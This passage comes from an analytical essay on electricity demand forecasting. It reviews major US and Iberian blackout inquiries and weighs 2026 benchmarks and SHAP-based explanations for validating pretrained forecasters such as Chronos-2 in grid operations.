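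SPP committed several thousand megawatts of mostly gas-fired generation in advance for December 22 to 25. It shed no load apart from a brief local cut of 29 MW caused by a voltage problem. Wind output was also high as the storm arrived, about 17,900 MW on December 22, so the result can't be credited to the method alone. It is still an example of an operator planning for a large forecast error. SPP could use the same method with a pretrained forecaster once it had a record of that forecaster's errors in similar weather.

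### Texas in 2021 and California in 2020

Winter Storm Uri led to the largest controlled load shedding in American history. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) puts the total at 23,418 MW, of which about 20,000 MW was in Texas. More than 4.5 million people there lost power, some for up to four days, and at least 210 people died during the event.

ERCOT's seasonal assessment forecast a winter peak of 57,699 MW in normal conditions and 67,208 MW in an extreme case. Demand on the evening of February 14 passed the extreme case and set a winter record of 69,871 MW. ERCOT later estimated that if it had not cut customers off, demand would have reached 76,819 MW the next day, about 9,600 MW above the extreme case. From the morning of February 15 to the early afternoon of February 17, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable.

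As in Elliott, plant outages mattered far more than the forecast. T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* reports that 51,173 MW was out of service in the worst hour, around 08:00 on February 16. Weather accounted for 54% of that capacity, outages that predated the storm for 15%, equipment problems for 14% and lack of fuel for 12%.

The seasonal forecast also served a different purpose from the forecasts in the Elliott inquiry. ERCOT prepared it months ahead to judge whether Texas had enough power plants, not to decide which ones to run the next day. A suitable check would have been to estimate how much electricity the homes and businesses of 2021 would use in the weather of an earlier severe storm, and see whether that exceeded the "extreme" case. Testing the forecast's accuracy over several ordinary winters would have revealed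 very little.

The inquiry's recommendation on forecasting covered staff as well as software. It asked operators to have staff with specialised knowledge of how weather affects load, including the extra demand when heat pumps switch to resistance heating. Less than two years later, operators in the south-eastern states underestimated demand partly because of this switch to resistance heating.

The outages in California were smaller and had a more complicated cause. During a heat wave across the western states, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ordered rotating cuts at around 18:30 on August 14 and 15, 2020. Demand was already falling from its afternoon peak, but solar output was falling faster. *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), which CAISO wrote with the state's utility regulator and energy commission, found no single root cause but named three factors: a heat storm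 beyond what the state had planned for, planning targets that did not secure enough supply for the early evening, and practices in the day-ahead market that made the shortage worse. It did not list a failure of CAISO's own short-term forecasting model among these factors.

The planning problem did involve a forecast, because the state set its supply requirements from a "1-in-2" forecast of each month's peak, which actual demand is as likely to exceed as to fall below, according to a briefing paper from the California State Assembly (2020). The state added a reserve margin, so planners did not expect to run short every other year. But even if the forecast was a perfectly accurate median, it could still have been a poor guide to an extreme week. The useful check here is to test the margin by calculating how much supply would remain at sunset in the hottest weather on record.

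The market problem came from low demand schedules, which are easy to mistake for a forecasting error. Companies that supply customers tell the day-ahead market how much electricity they expect to need, and the market schedules generation to match. On both days the companies' total was about 3,400 MW below the actual peak, according to the agencies' final analysis of January 2021. This made supply look more plentiful than it was, and the market accepted exports of power that California later needed. CAISO could have exposed the gap by comparing the companies' total with an independent forecast before the market closed.

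Old data may have been part of the cause. The final analysis recommended that distribution utilities send customer usage data more often to the other companies supplying their areas, to make those companies' schedules more accurate. In testimony to the state regulator, the consumer group UCAN argued that slow access to recent smart meter readings was degrading the companies' short-term forecasts. The same delay would also weaken a zero-shot forecaster.

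### Models that did not match the network

Besides forecasting demand, operators have to know whether the lines can carry the power. Software called a state estimator works this out from thousands of measurements of voltage and power flow, some of them missing or slightly wrong. It finds the set of voltages *x* that minimises

Σ [*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*)]² / *σᵢ*²,

where *zᵢ* is a measurement, *hᵢ*(*x*) is the value the network model predicts for it, and *σᵢ* is the typical error of that meter. Operators then use the result for contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or plant to see whether anything else would overload.

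The function *h* depends on which lines are in service. If the model includes a line that has failed, no choice of *x* will fit the measurements well. This happened twice on August 14, 2003, at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored the grid across a large area including northern Ohio. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the sequence of events in its 2004 final report.

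Shortly after noon, MISO's state estimator stopped producing a good solution because its model did not include the outage of a line in Indiana. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on. Staff noticed this at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because a line in Ohio had tripped in the meantime and the model still showed it in service. MISO had the estimator fully working by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread uncontrollably.

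Meanwhile, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had lost its control-room alarms at 14:14, and its operators didn't know. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its major lines sagged into trees and failed. The cascade that followed cut power to about 50 million people. According to the task force, shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the next major line failed could have prevented the cascade.

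The faults in MISO's software were easy to detect. The poor fit was a warning sign, and a timer could have alerted staff that the program had not run for over an hour. The task force's many recommendations included better modelling data and better sharing of that data between companies. Testing the software's accuracy before installation would not have helped, because the mathematics was sound and only the line data was out of date.

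Errors in a forecaster's inputs are harder to detect than errors in a state estimator's model. The estimator has more measurements than it needs, so an error in the model makes them disagree. A pretrained forecaster will return a plausible number from a faulty meter feed or an old temperature forecast, and the error becomes visible only when actual demand is known. An operator therefore has to check the inputs separately and confirm that every forecast is recent.

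The outage of September 8, 2011 began when one line failed in Arizona, and it spread in eleven minutes. It left about 2.7 million customers without power, including all of San Diego. Operators are supposed to prevent such outages with next-day studies. They simulate the next day's grid and remove each major line in turn to confirm that the rest of the grid would keep working.

A 2012 report by FERC and NERC found serious gaps in these studies. Some operators had not updated the part of the model that covered neighbouring grids, so it didn't reflect the plants and lines that would be in use there. Several had also left out equipment below 100 kV because they assumed it hardly affected the main grid. When the Arizona line failed, its power shifted onto this lower-voltage network and overloaded two transformers in California's Coachella Valley within a minute. Their loss pushed more power onto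 other routes, which then also failed.

Operators could have found the omission by comparing modelled flows with measured flows on an ordinary day, or by adding the lower-voltage equipment and repeating the study. FERC and NERC recommended that operators share their studies with neighbours and include both the external grids and the lower-voltage equipment that could affect the main system. A better demand forecast would have made no difference, because the network model used in the studies would still have been incomplete.

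### Correct information that nobody acted on

The Imperial Irrigation District, which ran the Coachella Valley transformers, had a working contingency analysis on the day of the 2011 outage. Less than an hour before the outage, the analysis showed that losing one transformer would overload the other enough to disconnect it, but the operator on duty was not watching its display. In 2003, FirstEnergy's staff received phone calls from neighbouring companies and MISO about trouble on its lines, but without their alarms they did not recognise how serious the trouble was.

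Before Winter Storm Elliott, the National Weather Service warned on December 14 of a high risk of severe cold from December 22 to 25, and grid operators sent alerts to power plants several days ahead. But plant owners did not have to respond to the alerts or confirm that their units were ready. More than 75% of the unit failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum at which owners had said the units could operate.

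PJM had also asked plants to update the information it used for scheduling, such as how much notice they needed to start. For December 23, only 37 of 578 gas-fired generators reported needing more time than usual. PJM learned of 92% of the forced outages less than an hour before they happened, or afterwards. It had enough weather information to expect trouble, but it planned with badly outdated data from the plants.

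No accuracy test would have exposed these faults. A drill might have, if plant operators had to show that their plants could start in the cold, or if control-room staff had to respond to a simulated warning. The equivalent for a model that forecasts a range is to decide beforehand what staff will do when the upper end of the range exceeds the available supply. Otherwise an accurate warning may have as little effect as the one in the Coachella Valley.

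### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal failed completely, in Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years. A panel of 49 experts, led by two from grid operators that the blackout had not affected, published its final report in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission system operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting causes.

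These causes mostly involved voltage. The panel found oscillations on the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how operators regulated voltage, and uneven ability to stabilise the system. Reactive power is what plants and other equipment supply or absorb to keep voltage steady. Generators in Spain cut their output rapidly or disconnected, and voltage rose further, which caused more plants to disconnect until the system collapsed. ENTSO-E's list of causes does not include forecasts of demand, wind or sun, so it does not support calling the blackout a forecasting failure.

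Small solar plants also make changes in net load hard to explain. The panel's factual report of October 2025 describes an increase in net load of roughly 300 MW on Spain's local grids during the minute before the main failures. Small generators, mostly rooftop solar panels, may have disconnected, demand may have risen, or both. Operators do not measure most of these panels individually, so a loss of solar output looks the same to them as a rise in demand. A forecasting model trained on net load would learn from data that already combines the two.

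With a more accurate forecast, Spanish operators would have known how many megawatts they needed, but not whether the plants supplying that power could hold the voltage down. To test that beforehand, engineers would have had to simulate rising voltage and oscillations with the plants due to run that day, using measurements of how those plants behaved. The panel's recommendations therefore focus on stronger operating practices, better system monitoring, and closer coordination and data exchange between the companies involved.

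## First view: judge the forecaster by its measured accuracy

Under the first view, an operator may use any forecasting model that makes smaller errors than its current one on data the new model has not seen, regardless of how it works. AEMO's dispatch test is already close to this rule, since it compares errors without examining the method.

Supporters can point out that operators already depend on forecasts they can't inspect. A utility that buys wind forecasts doesn't see the supplier's software, and few people in a control room could trace a temperature forecast back through the weather model that produced it. Operators trust these forecasts because they have compared past ones with what happened.

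A readable model can also be wrong. A regression with a single coefficient for cold would miss the extra demand from resistance heating, and a test on very cold days would reveal the error. A rule requiring readable models could make the grid less safe, because an operator might have to reject the more accurate forecast and cover the larger errors with extra reserve or, at worst, load shedding.

This argument helps pretrained forecasters only if they really are more accurate. Four benchmark studies from 2026 tested that, and their results disagree.

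### Demand on a German transmission grid

*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a system operator's work. The models forecast demand in the area of TransnetBW, the transmission operator for the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Every hour through 2024 and 2025, each model forecast the next 96 hours from past demand, weather and a holiday flag. The researchers used Chronos-2 zero-shot. They trained the other nine models on local records going back to 2015 and retrained them every month. The table shows a selection of the results.

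| Model | MAE (MW) | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, locally trained | 143.6 | 191.7 |
| Convolutional neural network, locally trained | 156.5 | 211.1 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), locally trained | 186.0 | 259.8 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 186.5 | 280.0 |
| Linear model, locally trained | 237.7 | 322.2 |
| Repeat the last day of the same type | 355.3 | 487.1 |

With no training on this grid, Chronos-2 made errors about half the size of the simple rule's. But its MAE was 30% higher than the best local model's and its RMSE was 46% higher, so its large misses were especially bad. It matched LightGBM on MAE but had a higher RMSE.

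Many of the large misses fell around holidays. Chronos-2 forecast too much demand before Christmas, when many people take the whole week off although December 24 is not an official holiday. In early January its forecast did not rise back to normal levels. The model's history doesn't reach back to the previous Christmas, so it had no local example. Chronos-2 also forecast too much demand on Good Friday 2024, possibly because the previous holiday had fallen on a Saturday and barely affected demand. When Hertel and colleagues added flags for long weekends and school holidays, the MAE fell only to 180 MW.

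The ranking changed for forecasts two to six hours ahead, where Chronos-2 beat every other model. An operator could therefore reasonably want it for intraday updates but not for the day-ahead schedule.

The linear model is the closest to readable in this comparison, and its average error was 94 MW higher than the local Transformer's. This supports the argument that requiring readable models could make forecasts less accurate. But the linear model has 940,128 weights, too many for anyone to read one by one. A rule could also accept an opaque model with an explanation attached. Some of the same researchers have tried this with Chronos-2 on this grid.

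The benchmark also doesn't show that a pretrained model is an operator's only alternative to a poor one. A single training run of the local Transformer took less than 12 minutes on one graphics processor. The larger cost is staff who can prepare the data and search for good settings, but a transmission operator can probably afford them for a forecast used to decide which power plants run.

### Peaks on local feeders

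Pretrained forecasters did better on low-voltage feeders, the cables that carry power to a few dozen homes and businesses. On 200 feeders in Baden-Württemberg, Hertel and colleagues measured an average error of 3.22 kW for zero-shot Chronos-2 and 3.18 kW for the local Transformer.

Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, tested the same feeders and found Chronos-2 clearly ahead. Over a four-day horizon, its error was 3.839 kW, against 4.184 kW for the best locally trained model, a decision-tree model called XGBoost. They forecast at 15-minute intervals, while Hertel and colleagues used hourly averages, so the kilowatt errors are not comparable. The rankings can be compared, and they differ at least partly because the two studies trained the local models differently. Kaas and colleagues trained theirs once,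 on a single year of data, and two of the three neural networks did worse than a simple average of the same weekday over the past four weeks. Hertel and colleagues tried 100 settings for each local model and retrained it monthly. In their study, one of those two network types beat the weekday average by 40%. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated conventional methods would probably narrow the gap with Chronos-2.

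They also tested something an average error can't show, which is whether a forecast would have warned of an overload. A fuse melts when the current stays too high for too long. The researchers therefore averaged the load over an hour and counted a peak whenever that average exceeded 40% of the feeder's maximum. They then calculated two scores:

recall = peaks correctly forecast / all actual peaks

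precision = peaks correctly forecast / all peaks forecast

For peaks in consumption, Chronos-2's central forecast had a recall of 72% and a precision of 79%. Using its 95% quantile instead raised recall to 98% but lowered precision to 38%. A grid company acting on the higher forecast would miss very few peaks, but more than six in ten of its warnings would be false. A system operator could apply the same method by replacing the fuse threshold with the supply it expects to have available.

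The 40% threshold is low because real overloads are too rare to score. About 16% of all readings counted as consumption peaks, so the results describe busy hours rather than emergencies. Even in these hours, Chronos-2's average error was 7.304 kW, nearly twice its overall average error.

Kaas and colleagues also found that Chronos-Bolt, an earlier model from Amazon, had a slightly lower MAE than every locally trained rival, but its 90% range contained only about 62% of actual values. Chronos-2's range contained almost exactly 90%. An operator that chose by MAE alone could have accepted Chronos-Bolt and then held far too little reserve.

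Both German studies gave the models better weather data than an operator would have. For TransnetBW, Hertel and colleagues used a reconstruction of past weather. On the feeders, both teams used weather forecasts issued only a few hours ahead, even to predict the fourth day. Every model that used weather had the same advantage, so the rankings may hold, but errors would be larger in actual operation. Without any weather or calendar inputs, Chronos-2's error on the feeders rose by a quarter, to 4.813 kW.

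### A wider benchmark

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence in favour of pretrained forecasters. It covers 54 energy datasets in nine categories and focuses on short-term forecasts. For comparison, the researchers tuned XGBoost and random forest, two methods based on decision trees, for each task and trained them on its full history. They measured each model's error as its RMSE divided by a base that makes series of different sizes comparable. Zero-shot Chronos-2 with covariates had a median error of 0.472, against 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forest. TiRex-2, a pretrained model with a different design, had a median error of 0.474.

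Decision trees are a fair standard, since they have won many forecasting competitions. But in the TransnetBW test, Chronos-2 also matched a decision-tree model, and six locally trained neural networks beat both. A transmission operator therefore can't conclude from this benchmark that Chronos-2 would beat the best model its own staff could train. Simeone's ERCOT benchmark doesn't settle the question either, because it compared mostly simple statistical models.

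The benchmark is more relevant to a company with hundreds of small forecasting tasks, or to a new solar farm with no records. Nobody would build a specialised model in these cases, so the realistic alternative to a pretrained model is often a crude rule.

### A study that found the errors too high

Za'ter and Hodge (2026) came to a much less favourable conclusion in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*. They tested five pretrained models zero-shot on day-ahead forecasts for Texas in 2018. The normalised mean absolute error (nMAE) ranged from 7.77% to 12.25% for demand and reached 14.03% for solar output. They judged these errors "far too high for practical grid operations".

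After fine-tuning on data from 2017, the same models had demand errors of 2.82% to 3.10%. Transformers that Za'ter and Hodge trained from scratch on the same data had errors of 3.09% to 3.21%, and older types of neural network had errors of 3.62% and 3.76%. With a full year of local data, pretraining gave only a small advantage over a modern local model. The advantage was larger with a fifth of the data, when errors were 5.08% to 5.34% for the pretrained models and 6.42% to 9.15% for the others.

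Za'ter and Hodge's day-ahead results don't support their claim that pretrained models often did better with 20% of the data than the older networks did with all of it. For demand, the best pretrained model had an error of 5.08% with 20% of the data, while the older networks had errors below 4% with the full year. The pretrained models needed roughly 60% to 80% of the data to catch up.

Differences in design help explain why the zero-shot errors were so much larger than in Germany. The models were older, and in this test they received no weather data. Za'ter and Hodge also forecast individual load zones, wind farms and solar farms, whereas many local ups and downs cancel out in the total for a whole grid. Obermeier and colleagues found that accuracy improved with aggregation.

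The length of the history may matter even more. Za'ter and Hodge gave each model a history twice as long as the forecast, so at most two days for a day-ahead forecast, or less if the model could not accept that much. TimesFM, which could take 512 five-minute readings, received less than 43 hours, and the smallest model received about 21. A history that covers only Thursday and Friday contains no local evidence about Saturdays. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 barely beat their simple rule even with a week of history, and that most of the improvement came by the time it had a month.

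Differences in forecast horizon and error scaling don't explain the gap, because both should have made the Texas errors look smaller. The Texas forecasts were for one day ahead rather than four, which is usually easier. Za'ter and Hodge also divided the error by the peak of each series, while Hertel and colleagues divided it by the average. If average demand is 60% of the peak, the Texas error of 7.77% of the peak equals about 13% of the average, compared with 2.88% for Chronos-2 at TransnetBW.

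The Texas results are therefore weak evidence against a current model that has weather data and a long history. They do show the accuracy an operator could get from a pretrained model with a short history and no weather data, and why the operator has to test the exact configuration it will use.

### SurgeForecast and the US operators' own forecasts

None of these four studies compared a pretrained model with grid operators' own forecasts. An evaluation of SurgeForecast, a version of Chronos-2 fine-tuned on demand from 53 US grid areas, appears to fill that gap. Its developer, tylergibbs1, announced in *Open load forecasts that beat US grid operators* (April 2026) that the model had beaten the day-ahead forecasts of six of the seven largest market operators in 2025, with an average error about 40% lower.

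The developer's model card, *surge-fm-v3* by Tylerbry1, lists the errors for each operator. The last column below, calculated from those errors, shows how much SurgeForecast's error could grow before it lost its lead.

| Operator | SurgeForecast MAE (MW) | Operator's filed forecast MAE (MW) | Growth in error that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 1,937 | 3,297 | 70% |
| California (CAISO) | 652 | 2,098 | 222% |
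| Texas (ERCOT) | 1,215 | 1,366 | 12% |
| Midwest (MISO) | 1,450 | 1,786 | 23% |
| New York (NYISO) | 501 | 560 | 12% |
| New England (ISO-NE) | 577 | 306 | Already behind |
| Central US (SPP) | 896 | 2,590 | 189% |

For each day it forecast, SurgeForecast received the temperatures that weather stations later recorded, an advantage no operator has. Tylerbry1 discloses this and expects percentage errors to be 10% to 20% higher with real temperature forecasts. SurgeForecast would keep all six wins if its errors were 10% higher, but would fall behind in Texas and New York if they were 20% higher. Even with the recorded temperatures, SurgeForecast was far less accurate than New England's own forecast.

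The timing probably helped SurgeForecast too. In the test, its history ran up to the start of each 24-hour period, whereas the operators had made their forecasts the day before, with several hours less data.

It is also unclear exactly what the operators' figures represent. Operators file them on Form EIA-930 with the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US energy statistics agency. The developer describes the filings as the production forecasts that operators use to schedule generation. In its instructions for the form, EIA (2022) asks for the day-ahead forecast that an operator produces in the normal course of business. The filings are therefore real operator forecasts, but the instructions don't establish that operators used those same versions to decide which plants ran. EIA also doesn't require the forecast to be directly comparable with the demand that the operator reports.

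An operator's demand forecast can include battery charging that its reported demand leaves out. In an example from a later version of EIA's instructions, customers use 12 MWh in an hour and a battery takes another 3 MWh to charge. The operator should report demand of 12 MWh. If its forecast includes the charging, a correct forecast of 15 MWh would appear 3 MWh too high when compared with reported demand.

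Something like this may have happened in California. *Bellwether* (2026), a small forecasting project that uses the same data, leaves California out of its operator comparison because the filed forecast and the filed demand diverge at midday for no known reason. By SurgeForecast's figures, the forecasts filed by California and SPP were less accurate than repeating the previous day's demand. That would be an extraordinary failure for two large operators, especially SPP, whose analysis of forecast errors FERC and NERC held up as an example. Mismatched data is at least as likely an explanation as poor forecasting.

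The PJM results are also inconsistent. Tylerbry1 gives SurgeForecast's average error there as both 1,937 MW and 1.22%, which together imply average demand of about 159,000 MW. That is well above even PJM's evening peak during Winter Storm Elliott, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

Without California, SPP and PJM, SurgeForecast's average error is 936 MW and the operators' is 1,005 MW. The developer estimates that using real weather forecasts would raise the model's error by 10% or more, and a 10% increase would put it slightly above the operators'. The result is still impressive for a model that took about seven minutes to fine-tune on one graphics processor. But it doesn't show that SurgeForecast would have beaten the operators in service, and Tylerbry1 recommends the model for research and reference only.

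### The rule this view would write

A rule based on accuracy has to be stricter than "choose the model with the lowest average error". Chronos-Bolt's narrow ranges and Chronos-2's holiday errors would both have escaped a test that used the MAE alone, and SurgeForecast's results depend on temperatures that nobody could have known. A careful supporter of this view might write:

An operator may use a forecaster of any design after it has run live beside the current forecast for a full year, using only the data available at the time. At each lead time the operator will use, its MAE and RMSE must be no higher than the current forecast's, and its prediction ranges must contain the stated share of actual values. It must also meet these standards on holidays and on the hottest and coldest days, scored separately, with shortfalls weighted by their cost. The operator keeps scoring both forecasts afterwards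 and switches back if the new one performs worse.

Based on the German results, zero-shot Chronos-2 would be a good candidate for forecasts two to six hours ahead. It would fail against both the local Transformer and LightGBM on the four-day forecast because of its higher RMSE. SurgeForecast would need a new evaluation using real temperature forecasts and each operator's record of the forecast it used.

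## Second view: require the forecaster to be explained

Supporters of the second view think a forecaster needs more than a good score on past data before operators rely on it. They want someone who knows the grid to confirm that its forecasts change with cold, sunshine and holidays the way demand does.

One argument for requiring an explanation is that the test period may not include all the conditions the model will face. A year of shadow operation with a mild winter doesn't test the model in a severe one, but an expert who sees that it barely reacts to temperature can reject it before one occurs. A model can also score well for a poor reason. If it had learned only that demand is low in December, it would do well around Christmas but fail in a cold working week early in the month.

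The other argument is that control room operators need to know why a forecast changed before they can decide how to respond. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's peak jumps by 2,000 MW overnight. Operators should start more plants if a colder weather forecast caused the jump, and call a technician if a faulty meter did. The Elliott inquiry gives this argument some support, since operators who understood their forecasting process did somewhat better than those who treated it as a black box.

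### How SHAP divides up a forecast

The most popular tool for explaining energy forecasts is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a model's prediction among its inputs according to how much each one changed it. The method comes from game theory, where it shares out a payoff among players who earned it together. Software runs the model on every combination of inputs and credits each input with the average change it makes when it joins the others. For input *i* out of *n* inputs,

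SHAP(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − 1 − |*S*|)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast the model makes from *S* alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

An invented case with two inputs shows the arithmetic.

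| Inputs supplied | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| None | 9,000 |
| Temperature | 9,200 |
| Past load | 9,900 |
| Temperature and past load | 10,300 |

Temperature raises the forecast by 200 MW when it is added first and by 400 MW when it is added after past load, so its SHAP value is the average, 300 MW. Past load raises it by 900 MW when added first and by 1,100 MW when added after temperature, so its value is 1,000 MW. The two values sum to 1,300 MW, the difference between the forecast with both inputs and the forecast with neither. SHAP values always sum to this difference, which is why an operator can read them in megawatts.

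The number of model runs required doubles with every input, and each hour of history counts as an input. Standard software therefore samples only some of the combinations, which is still slow. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that one common sampling method needs 4,368,000 model runs to explain a single week-ahead load forecast.

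### Explaining Chronos-2 on a German grid

Some of the same researchers reduced this to 128 runs for pretrained forecasters in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues, 2026). They made day-ahead forecasts for the German transmission operator TransnetBW from October 2024 to September 2025. They sorted the inputs into seven groups, which have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Four groups were stretches of past load: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything earlier. The other three were temperature, solar irradiance, and a flag for Sundays and public holidays.

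Chronos-2 accepts gaps in its history and works without covariates, so the researchers could leave out a group of inputs. When they left out every group, they used the average load of the previous 48 weeks as the forecast. A full explanation took about five seconds for Chronos-2 and about six minutes for TabPFN-TS, a pretrained model that treats forecasting as filling in missing entries in a table.

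| Model | Local training data | MAE (MW) | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8.75 years | 150.2 | 206.8 |
| Chronos-2 | None | 156.2 | 229.1 |
| TabPFN-TS | None | 163.2 | 250.5 |
| Transformer | 1 year | 213.4 | 318.9 |
| Chronos-2, past load only | None | 214.0 | 356.9 |
| Repeat the last day of the same type | None | 325.9 | 451.2 |

Chronos-2's MAE was only 4% higher than the best local model's, compared with 30% higher in the four-day benchmark on the same grid. The shorter forecast horizon may explain part of the difference. The local model was also weaker here because its training data ended a year before the test began, while the benchmark team retrained theirs every month. All the models used reconstructed weather, as in that benchmark.

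Past load received 89% of the attribution for Chronos-2. The holiday flag received 4.5%, temperature 3.6% and irradiance 2.7%. Removing these three covariates still raised the model's MAE by 37%. Past load sets the general level of demand, which accounts for most of the megawatts, but much of the accuracy comes from the smaller corrections the covariates make.

Hertel and colleagues then plotted a year of explanations against the weather and the calendar. Below 15°C, the temperature input raised the forecast when a day was colder than the previous one and lowered it when the day was warmer, as expected where some heating is electric. Less sunshine also raised the forecast, because rooftop panels cover less of their owners' demand. The holiday flag lowered the forecast on holidays and raised it on the first working day afterwards. The researchers concluded that both pretrained models use the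 covariates in line with expert knowledge.

#### The miss on January 7

The models performed poorly on several days near public holidays, including October 4, December 23, January 7, June 20 and June 23. January 7, 2025 was the first working day after the Christmas period, since January 6 is a public holiday in Baden-Württemberg. In Chronos-2's forecast for that day, the holiday flag correctly raised the predicted load, because people were going back to work. But the previous day's low load pulled the forecast down too far. By January 8, the model's recent history included a normal working day, which strongly influenced the new, more accurate forecast.

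This diagnosis is useful because an operator who saw it at midnight would know that the forecast depended heavily on a holiday's demand. The operator could also look up the model's prediction without the last day, since that run is already among the 128.

It is less useful as a warning. May 2, the day after another public holiday, had the same pattern, with the holiday flag raising the forecast and the previous day lowering it. Hertel and colleagues don't list May 2 among the difficult days, so an operator could not have told from the direction of the attributions which of the two forecasts to distrust. Knowing the cause also did little to improve the forecasts. The researchers suggest adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays, but in the four-day benchmark those inputs reduced Chronos-2's error by only about 3%.

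### What attributions leave out

SHAP values describe the model, and people have to supply the link to the real world. Hertel and colleagues explain the effect of irradiance in two ways. In the main text, they point to rooftop solar, which lowers the load on the grid when the sun shines. In an appendix, they say the irradiance attributions peak in summer because of cooling on sunny days, which would raise the load. Both effects exist, and the SHAP values can't separate them. Expert approval is a weak test if experts can find a plausible explanation for either direction.

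Two similarly accurate models can also have quite different explanations. In the 2025 paper, Hertel and colleagues built SHAPformer, a Transformer trained with random inputs missing so that it could handle the incomplete inputs SHAP uses. Its RMSE on week-ahead load was 265.9 MW, against 263.1 MW for an ordinary Transformer. Past load ranked first in SHAPformer's explanations. The researchers explained the ordinary Transformer with a standard SHAP method and their own variant of it, and both gave more weight to the hour and the day of the week. They consider either pattern a reasonable basis for a forecast, so a validator would have no grounds for rejecting either model. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the correct explanations, SHAPformer's came close to them. The standard method was less accurate but correctly ignored inputs that were pure noise, while the researchers' variant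 gave those inputs some weight.

#### Inputs that never occur

Many SHAP methods replace a missing input with values sampled from other days. Hertel and colleagues note that this can produce 30°C in winter, or a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. A model's output for such inputs may be arbitrary, but it is still averaged into the explanation. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) measured the effect on synthetic data with known answers. A quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data contained very little noise, and two thirds when it contained more.

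The TransnetBW study avoids invented weather by leaving inputs out. One could add that gaps are normal for Chronos-2, which, as Ansari and colleagues describe, receives a marker for every missing value. That is a good defense for most of the 128 runs. It is less convincing for the seven that contain weather or holiday data but no past load, because the model then cannot tell whether the grid uses 60 MW or 6,000 MW. Under the SHAP formula, a quarter of the weight in each past-load value comes from comparisons that start with no load history, so the 89% depends partly on a situation that no operator would create.

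#### The same explanation for different behaviour

Suppose two models both produce the four forecasts in the invented case above, on a day when the temperature is −5°C. If the temperature fell to −10°C, the first model would add 800 MW to its forecast and the second would add nothing. Temperature still gets 300 MW in both explanations, because the software ran each model only with the temperature at −5°C or left out.

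Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It applies to methods that share two properties with SHAP. The attributions must add up to the difference from a baseline, and where inputs act separately, each must get the value it would have alone. For models as flexible as neural networks, a user who sees only such attributions cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Stated formally,

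sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the model does and doesn't behave in the way the user is testing for. A coin toss reaches the same limit. The researchers also trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three of images, and SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test.

Hertel and colleagues could fairly reply that the theorem covers the worst case among all possible models, and that a forecaster trained on real data probably isn't that case. They also collected explanations for every day of a year, which together reveal far more than a single one. Their plots would probably expose a model that ignored temperature. But the plots stop at about −5°C, and an operator preparing for a severe winter needs to know how the model behaves below that.

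The explanations also cover only the central forecast. Reserves depend on the upper quantiles, which Hertel and colleagues leave to future work. SHAP values don't put any limit on the error either, because they add up to the forecast even when it is 3,000 MW too low.

### Response tests

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about a model and running the model many times to answer it. For a load forecaster, a validator could take the history from a real January week, keep every other input fixed, and lower tomorrow's temperature to −5°C, then −10°C, then −15°C. The predicted load should rise at each step. Chronos-2 needed 66 milliseconds per forecast in the TransnetBW study, so testing 40 temperatures would take under three seconds. The same test works for the upper quantiles.

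The validator has to write down the expected answer first, and it has to be more specific than "more extreme weather means more load." *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (2023) gives the example of a city above about 41°C, where nearly every air conditioner is already running and each further degree adds less load. In extreme cold, each further degree of cooling can add more, as it did during Elliott, when heat pumps switched to resistance heating. A model could pass a test that checked only for rising load and still forecast thousands of megawatts too little. The expected curve therefore needs numbers, which have to come from meter data or earlier cold spells.

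Three studies from late 2026 suggest that tests like this would find real faults. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, simulated simple machines, changed a future input and compared the predicted effect with the true one. Chronos-2 predicted the right direction, but only 0.33 to 0.80 of the true effect. If a cold snap added 3,000 MW of demand, a forecast with that error would be 600 to 2,000 MW too low. TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS hardly responded, because their standard interfaces use only the input's value at the same moment, while effects in these machines build up over time, as they do in a house that cools overnight.

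Part of the cause is how Chronos-2 prepares its inputs. After rescaling a value, it applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that compresses large numbers. A temperature two standard deviations above the mean becomes 1.44, and a temperature four above becomes only 2.09. Won found that undoing the compression strengthened the response in five of six machine types but reduced the error in only two. Fine-tuning for 26 minutes on simulated machines worked better, bringing the response to between 0.83 and 0.96 of its true size, but the model lost some of its ordinary forecasting skill.

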